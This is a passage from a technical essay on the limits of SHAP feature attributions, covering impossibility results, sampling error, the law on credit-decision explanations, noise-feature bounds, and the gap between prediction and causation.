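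Huang and Marques-Silva first found such cases by searching through small Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* then proves that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above two or three. These results don't show how common the problems are in trained models. The follow-up report *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges that critics may object to the limited set of example classifiers and point to other definitions of the Shapley value.

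In this argument, "irrelevant" describes a logical property of the classifier for one case. It doesn't depend on the outcome Y, so an irrelevant feature isn't necessarily noise. In the two-feature table, feature 2 matters greatly whenever feature 1 is 0, and it could be an excellent predictor of Y.

A noise feature can be relevant in the logical sense. Fixing the refused applicant's income and missed payments doesn't guarantee a refusal, because a higher application number would have led to approval, so the number belongs to the only abductive explanation of the refusal. An applicant who earns $100,000 and has missed two payments scores at least 640 whatever the number is, so the number is irrelevant to that decision. If that number is 1,000, its SHAP value is still −8, which is correct for the score but has no bearing on the approval.

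Logic-based explanations identify the feature values that guarantee an output, while SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the features. In the two-feature table, the average includes cases in which feature 1 is 0, so the model's behaviour in those cases affects the SHAP values. This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't make a SHAP ranking a list of what determined a decision.

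The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé propose a new definition of SHAP scores to overcome the flaws, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this involves a new value function. A different value function could help. For example, a group of features could earn 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature table, feature 1 would then get 1 and feature 2 would get 0. This kind of score would also make the learned noise in the loan case more prominent, because income, missed payments and the application number would each get a third, since the refusal requires all three.

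### Predicting the effect of a change

People often use SHAP values to work out what would happen if an input changed. Kumar and colleagues compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ when every feature equals 1. If the features are independent with mean 0, every SHAP value is 1 in both models. But raising x₂ from 1 to 2 raises the first model's output by 1 and the second model's by 2.

Even the direction of the effect can be wrong. Take two models with a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the background data:

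f(x) = x

g(x) = 1 − x if x is at least 0, and 1 + 3x if x is below 0

Both models have an average output of 0, and both output 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the SHAP value of x there is 0.5 for each. A small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no test using only a feature's SHAP value can guarantee better results than random guessing about how the model responds to changes in that feature near a given case. The same is true of any other method whose attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction and that explains each term of an additive model separately.

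The theorem requires continuous features, background data with some values outside the range of changes being studied, and a class of models flexible enough to include functions like g. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last requirement, but linear models don't. SHAP does identify the effect of a change in a linear model, so the theorem doesn't affect the loan calculations.

This is a worst-case result. Any test will fail on some pair of models, but SHAP could still work well for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. At 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the attributions could be used to tell which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive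 to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

The experiments support the theorem for small changes. SHAP isn't designed to measure the effects of small changes, because it compares each case with the whole background, but people still use it to draw conclusions about them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

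If a feature's exact marginal SHAP value is nonzero, an auditor can still conclude that the model's output must depend on that feature somewhere, though not necessarily near this case. A nonzero conditional SHAP value doesn't prove such dependence, and a value of zero doesn't show whether the output depends on the feature.

An auditor can use marginal SHAP to discover that a model uses an application number, then measure the effect by running the model with different numbers. In the loan case, trying all 10,000 numbers gives 7,500 approvals and 2,500 refusals. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly like this whenever the question is specific enough. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity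 more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

### Errors from sampling and the choice of background

In practice, most SHAP values are estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact values for Boolean classifiers and reported that the values essentially never matched and the feature rankings almost never matched.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports much better results for SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer built models as sums of separate functions so they could calculate the correct contributions. For models of house prices, criminal reoffending and credit risk, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 means the relative contributions are correct, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. SHAP was also the best method on 2,000 artificial models, but every method's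 error grew with the number of features and interactions.

The two comparisons measure different things. Carmichael and Scheirer add up the attributions of interacting features before checking them, so their comparison doesn't test how SHAP divides an interaction between features, and Boolean classifiers consist largely of interactions. Huang and Marques-Silva's exact values also assume that all inputs are equally likely, which may not match the background data the software uses.

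The size of the background sample matters even for a linear model. Suppose applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000. In a background sample of 100 applicants, the average income has a standard error of $3,000, so income's SHAP value of +40 has a standard error of 6 points. That error is almost as large as the application number's entire SHAP value, which has a standard error of only about 0.6 points.

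Fast approximations add further error. In a study of eight versions of SHAP, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a model to predict the attributions in a single step, as a lender or bank might to explain decisions immediately. On average, this model identified the same top feature as a slower estimate in 80% of cases for marginal SHAP and 63% for conditional SHAP.

Taking a larger sample does not determine which people to use as the background. Suppose the refused applicant wanted a type of loan that attracts people with higher incomes and more missed payments. Applicants for that type of loan average $78,000 in income, 1.8 missed payments and a score of 612.

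| Feature | SHAP value compared with all applicants | SHAP value compared with applicants for the same type of loan |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | +4 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −6 |
| Application number | −8 | −8 |
| Sum | +2 | −10 |

Both columns are correct, but the application number has the smallest value in one and the largest in the other. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* points out that using a single fixed reference case avoids sampling error but requires a strong assumption about the missing features. If that assumption is unsuitable, more data can't correct it.

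The auditor also has to explain the model that made the decision, since a refitted version may rank the features differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims to prove that when features are strongly correlated and many models fit the data about equally well, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. That result concerns correlated features, so it doesn't justify a model's use of an independent random number.

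### What the law requires lenders to explain

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness.

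Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from most of those duties. Since the article applies only to high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect on lenders before December 2027.

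In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, already entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. According to the rule's official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

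The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. If the scoring formula has no interactions, both comparisons give marginal SHAP values, each with a different background. Under the commentary, other methods are also acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

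Both laws require an explanation of the decision and of the system behind it. Neither requires the explanation to show that the factors predict default, although other rules cover accuracy and discrimination. An accurate explanation to the refused applicant would mention the application number, and removing it from the SHAP values as noise could make the explanation false. In the US, the lender need not explain in its notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice might list the application number without revealing that the lender had assigned it at random.

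### What to report with each attribution

An audit report should show which comparison the SHAP value represents, how precise the value is, and the results of other tests. The entries for the refused applicant's application number could be as follows.

| What to state | Entry for the application number |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The version that made the decision; its score in points, with approval at 605 |
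| Attribution | −8 points, in a score of 602 compared with an average of 600 |
| Value function and background | Marginal SHAP; a random sample of 100 from all applicants |
| Sampling error | Standard error of about 0.6 points |
| Interactions | None: the number's contribution doesn't depend on the other features |
| Effect of changing only this feature | 7,500 of the 10,000 possible numbers lead to approval |
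| Predictive usefulness | No improvement on held-out loans, reported with a confidence interval |
| Link to protected attributes | None, because the lender assigns the numbers at random |
| Conclusion | The number changed this decision and is not evidence about repayment |

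## When do SHAP values say something about the world?

Unlike auditors, who want to know what a model does, scientists who rank genes, risk factors or economic indicators by SHAP usually want to learn about the patients, cells or economies behind the data. Their conclusions are sound only if the fitted model is close enough to the target function, and even then the conclusions are about prediction, not cause and effect.

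### A ranking of molecular features

Lipid nanoparticles are tiny fat particles that carry RNA drugs and vaccines into cells. Most of those injected into a vein end up in the liver, but drug developers would like to send them to other organs. In *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026) collected 476 formulations from 81 studies and described each by 808 features of its chemistry and composition. They trained three models to predict whether a formulation would accumulate mainly in the liver. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP in each model, combined the three rankings, and called the top features "key drivers of extrahepatic accumulation" (accumulation outside the liver).

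With more features than formulations, the models could easily learn noise, so Mehradfar and colleagues refitted them using only the top 20 features by SHAP. On held-out formulations, the random forest's AUC stayed at 0.866, the boosted trees' fell from 0.874 to 0.851, and logistic regression's fell from 0.839 to 0.724. Because the SHAP ranking did not use the held-out outcomes, these results are good evidence that the 20 features together contain much of the predictive information. But some of the 20 could still be useless, and correlated features further down the list might do just as well.

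The data were split randomly into training and held-out sets, so formulations from the same study could appear in both. A feature that only identifies the lipid one laboratory prefers could then improve predictions on the held-out set without helping anyone design a new lipid.

### SHAP and true effects in business research

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They judged that 63 papers (42%) drew conclusions about the data from these explanations, and that another 15% used ambiguous language. Typical claims were that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome or matters more than another feature.

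To test such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with known marginal effects. A marginal effect is how much the outcome changes per unit of a feature. They measured agreement in three ways:

- Directionality is the share of cases in which a feature's attribution has the same sign as its true effect. If the true effect is close to zero, the attribution must instead be less than 1% of the largest one.
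- Concordance is the rank correlation between the attributions and the true effects.
- Relevance is the share of the k largest true effects that are also among the k largest attributions.

The main simulation had 5,000 loan applicants with ten features each, and a linear formula determined who got a loan. A neural network predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy, but SHAP did no better than random numbers on directionality and concordance. In a second experiment with 100 datasets, all the features were independent and the outcomes contained no random error. SHAP still generally got the sign right less than half the time when there were more than 20 features.

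Most of this failure would occur even if the model had learned no noise, because the sign of a SHAP value in a linear model depends on whether the case is above or below the feature's mean. In the loan model from the previous section, a higher income raises the score, but an applicant who earns $40,000 gets a SHAP value of −40 for income because the average is $60,000. Even with a perfect model, the sign of a SHAP value would match the sign of the real effect only about half the time.

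Learned noise may explain why the score fell below one half. The coefficients in the second experiment were random whole numbers from −10 to 10. If all 21 values were equally likely, about one feature in 21 had a coefficient of zero and was useless. A perfect model would then score about 0.52, and a model that used every useless feature would score about 0.48.

Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its mean, which recovers the feature's coefficient if the model is linear. In the loan simulation, this raised the average concordance from near 0 to about 0.6. But the recovered coefficient is still the model's. In the example model f̂ = 0.5x + 0.1z, dividing z's attribution of −0.1 by −1 gives 0.1, whether z is noise (world A) or a real predictor (world B).

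They used these normalised values to find out what else affects agreement:

- Accuracy helped. Agreement rose as the network's AUC increased from 0.60 to 0.93 and then 0.99, but it was still imperfect at 0.99.
- Independent features helped. In the original data, credit score depended on credit history and other features. Overall agreement improved once credit score and having a cosigner no longer depended on other features.
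- Simplicity helped. A network with two hidden units had an AUC of about 0.98, nearly as high as one with 100 units, and its SHAP values agreed better with the true effects on several measures.
- Averaging the explanations of ten networks improved agreement for LIME but not significantly for SHAP.

Independence helps partly because of how the study defines a true effect. Its definition includes indirect effects, such as the effect of credit history through credit score. Marginal SHAP changes one entry at a time, so it would miss these indirect effects even if it explained the exact formula.

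Ragodos and colleagues also tested their advice on real home-loan data, where it brought SHAP values closer to the coefficients of a published logistic regression. Those coefficients are estimates from a fitted model, so this test is weaker evidence than the simulations. They conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about data, not to confirm them.

### A limit on the credit to noise features

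With independent features and squared error, the noise features' squared SHAP values, averaged over the data and added up, cannot exceed the model's excess error. The excess error is the model's mean squared distance from the target function.

The proof uses the functional ANOVA decomposition, which Herren and Hahn connect to SHAP. This decomposition splits a function of independent features into a constant and one component for each group of features. The component for a single feature is the effect of that feature alone, and the component for a larger group is the interaction among its features. The components have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the function.

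Apply this to the model's error, f̂ − f*. Let m be the constant and V_A the variance of the component for group A. The excess error is the average square of f̂ − f*, so

excess error = m² + Σ V_A

Because SHAP is linear, a noise feature's attribution comes entirely from f̂ − f*. SHAP divides each component equally among its |A| features, so each of them gets 1/|A| of it, with an average square of V_A/|A|². The components are uncorrelated, so these squares add up across groups:

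E[φⱼ²] = Σ V_A / |A|², summed over the groups A that contain feature j

Now add up the noise features. A group contains at most |A| of them, so its component contributes at most |A| × V_A/|A|² = V_A/|A|, which is no more than V_A. Therefore

Σ E[φⱼ²] over all noise features ≤ Σ V_A ≤ excess error

For example, if the error is 0.1z + 0.1xz and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the excess error is 0.02. The SHAP value of z is 0.1z + 0.05xz, and its average square is 0.0125. The two sides are equal when noise features have no interactions and the rest of the model is exactly right.

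The bound gives a test for individual features. A feature's score, its mean absolute SHAP, is never larger than the square root of its average squared SHAP, so a feature whose score exceeds the square root of the excess error cannot be noise. In the regression with one real feature, 50 noise features and 1,000 rows, the excess error is about 0.055, so the threshold is about 0.23. The real feature passes with a score of 0.40. A weak real feature with a score of 0.04 fails, so failing the test does not prove that a feature is noise.

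The bound is much weaker for the sum of many scores. Fifty noise features with a combined average square of 0.055 could have mean absolute SHAP values that sum to 1.66. The actual sum in the example is about 1.03, more than twice the real feature's score.

The same argument covers the real features. For every feature, the gap between its SHAP values under the fitted model and the target function comes from f̂ − f*. The average squared gap, summed over all features, also cannot exceed the excess error. If the excess error approaches zero, the fitted model's SHAP values therefore approach those of the target function.

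Marginal SHAP loses this guarantee when features are correlated. Suppose a dataset contains a useless column z and an exact copy, z′. The model 0.5x + 10z − 10z′ makes the same predictions as 0.5x on every real row, so its excess error in world A is zero. Yet z and z′ get attributions of 10z and −10z′, far larger than that of x. Conditional SHAP keeps the guarantee if we know the joint distribution of the features exactly. For any order in which the features become known, their contributions to the error are uncorrelated, so the mean squares of these contributions add up to the error's variance. SHAP then averages the contributions over all orders, which cannot increase that total.

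### Why the excess error is hard to know

A test on held-out data measures the excess error and the irreducible error together:

expected squared error = E[(Y − f*)²] + excess error

In the 50-feature regression, the total error is 1 + 0.055 = 1.055, where 0.055 is the excess error. Someone with real data sees only the total, which could equally be 0.6 + 0.455, so they can be sure only that the excess error is at most 1.055. That limits a noise feature's score to about 1.03, which is too loose a bound to help when the real feature scores 0.40.

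The irreducible error is usually unknown, as Molnar and colleagues point out, but a more accurate second model gives a lower bound on the first model's excess error. If the second model's expected squared error is 1.02, the first model's excess error must be at least 0.035, but it could be much larger. Repeated measurements at identical feature values are more informative, because we can estimate the irreducible error from the variation in their outcomes and subtract it from the total error. Few observational datasets contain enough of them.

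High accuracy limits how large a noise feature's SHAP values can be, but it doesn't guarantee that real features will rank above noise features. Suppose a model explains 96% of the variance of an outcome whose standard deviation is 1. Its expected squared error is 0.04, so no noise feature can have a mean absolute SHAP above 0.2. But one noise feature could cause all of that error, in which case its root mean square SHAP would be 0.2, higher than the 0.17 of a real feature that accounts for 3% of the variance.

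Low accuracy doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, either. The 50-feature model explains only about 16% of the variance, out of a possible 20%, and still ranks the real feature first by a wide margin.

For a classifier, the bound applies to SHAP values of the predicted probability and to the squared error of that probability. It does not apply to SHAP values of the log odds, and there is no simple way to convert an AUC such as 0.87 into an excess error.

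### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Two models with the same small error can use different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) therefore studies all the good models in a chosen class, such as all linear models, at once. It calls them the "Rashomon set", which contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most a chosen amount above that of a reference model.

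For each model in the set, they measure "model reliance", the ratio form of permutation importance, where 1 means no importance. "Model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

We can calculate this range for the linear models in worlds A and B. The table covers every model whose expected squared error is within 0.01 of the best, and also shows the range of mean absolute SHAP for comparison.

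| Feature | Model class reliance | Range of mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x, world A | 1.40 to 1.59 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
| z, world A (noise) | 1 | 0 to 0.08 |
| z, world B (real) | 1 to 1.04 | 0 to 0.16 |

Every good model relies on x, so x is important whichever one the analyst fits. In world A, the good models differ in how much they use z, but none gains accuracy from it. In world B, z is a real predictor, but some nearly optimal models don't use it. A range that includes 1 therefore shows only that a model can do almost as well without the feature, not that the feature is useless.

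Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied a large class of models that predict its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that the class contains an accurate model that relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. The calculation is also difficult for complex models, and they describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

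Agyekum and Obese trained one series of random forests to forecast inflation from economic data as first published, and another from the same data after later revisions. The two series had similar typical errors at a horizon of three months, 0.92 and 0.90 percentage points. But PCE inflation, a measure based on consumer spending, ranked sixth of nine features in the models trained on the original data, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.039, and first in those trained on the revised data, with 0.778. An economist would draw opposite conclusions about its importance from the two rankings.

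Agyekum and Obese attribute the difference to heavy revisions of the PCE data. The revisions they report average 1.4 percentage points. That is implausibly large for annual inflation and may come partly from changes in the index's base year, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Neither set of forests beat the simple forecast that inflation would stay the same, so neither ranking is a good guide to what drives inflation.

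### Held-out data, refitting and stated uncertainty

Molnar and colleagues argue that interpreting a fitted model can reveal something about the process behind the data if the model approximates that process well enough. Most of their recommendations are about establishing that it does. They recommend measuring error on held-out data, or by repeated cross-validation if the sample is small. Researchers who also use the data to choose the model's settings need a separate inner round of validation for that choice.

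They should also start with simple models and accept a more complex one only if it predicts substantially better. A linear or additive model is easier to check and often loses little accuracy. Molnar and colleagues cite studies of credit scoring, heart disease and fetal growth in which simple models matched or nearly matched complex ones.

An uncertainty interval for a claim about the world has to account for how much the model would change with a different training sample. Refitting the model on new samples captures this variation, while repeating SHAP on the same model with different background samples measures only the precision of the calculation. With 100 rows, the learned coefficient of z has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across samples. Averaging the signed coefficients from 16 independent samples reduces the standard error to 0.025. The average would then be near 0 in world A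 and near 0.1 in world B, a difference of four standard errors.

Most researchers have only one sample and refit the model on parts of it. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their rows, so an interval that treats the five models as independent will be too narrow. Freiesleben's method for permutation importance is meant for claims about the world.

### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

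*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a post in Christoph Molnar's newsletter, objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use explanation methods until researchers have perfected them. Molnar argues that an example of a method failing is not a reason to abandon it, and that practitioners should use imperfect methods if the benefits outweigh the harm. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of how a model works. He concedes that showing a net benefit is hardly feasible, because it would take a representative sample of real applications and a way to measure success.

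The coherence he describes is evidence about the model. Even in world A, several methods could correctly agree that the example model contains the term 0.1z.

A SHAP ranking can still be useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 rows contains 50 noise features and one weak real feature with a coefficient of 0.05. By calculation, the real feature would be among the ten with the highest SHAP scores about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for ten features chosen at random. At least nine of the ten would still be noise, so testing them all is worthwhile if each test is cheap but hard to justify if each is a clinical trial. Researchers can estimate in advance how many features will make the shortlist by chance by adding noise columns to the data.

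The follow-up needs new data. If we took the highest-scoring of the 50 noise features and tested it on the same 1,000 rows, as if we had chosen it beforehand, its p-value would typically be about 0.014. On new rows, it would pass the usual 5% threshold only one time in 20.

### Prediction and causation

Even SHAP values of the target function describe only how features help predict the outcome. Ragodos and colleagues note that the marginal effects in their study are also descriptive, and that interpreting them causally requires further assumptions, such as that the analysis omits no relevant variable.

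Suppose smoking, c, stains people's fingers and raises their risk of lung disease. The stain is x = c + u and the risk is Y = c + ε, where c, u and ε are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the dataset records only the stain, the target function is 0.5x. A model that learns it exactly has no excess error, and SHAP correctly gives the stain a value of 0.5x. The stain would also improve predictions on held-out data. But scrubbing it off would not change anyone's risk. If the dataset also recorded smoking, the target function would be c, and the stain's marginal SHAP value would be zero.

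A real cause can also have a SHAP value of zero. Suppose exercise lowers blood pressure, and blood pressure alone determines the risk of a stroke. A perfect model with both features uses only blood pressure, so marginal SHAP gives exercise a value of zero, even though exercise reduces the risk by lowering blood pressure.

A SHAP ranking can recover causes when the predictive features are also the causal ones, as they largely were in Chen and colleagues' simulated gene experiment. With observational data, researchers need grounds other than the ranking to assume that the predictive features are causal. Ragodos and colleagues cite a study that used SHAP to find features important for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. Causal forests can still give wrong answers if an unrecorded factor affects both the feature and the outcome.

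An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the feature themselves. Mehradfar and colleagues cite one, not part of their training data, that compared nanoparticles made from the same four ingredients in different proportions. When the share of ionizable lipid, the ingredient that binds the RNA, rose from 36% to 55% and the shares of cholesterol and PEG-lipid fell, the liver's share of protein production dropped from 61% to 48% and the lungs' share rose from 2% to 21%. This result agrees with the direction of the effects in the SHAP analysis and is much stronger evidence than that analysis that composition matters. The proportions changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used the same ingredients throughout, so it didn't test the features of the ionizable lipid's molecular structure, which are most of the top-ranked features.
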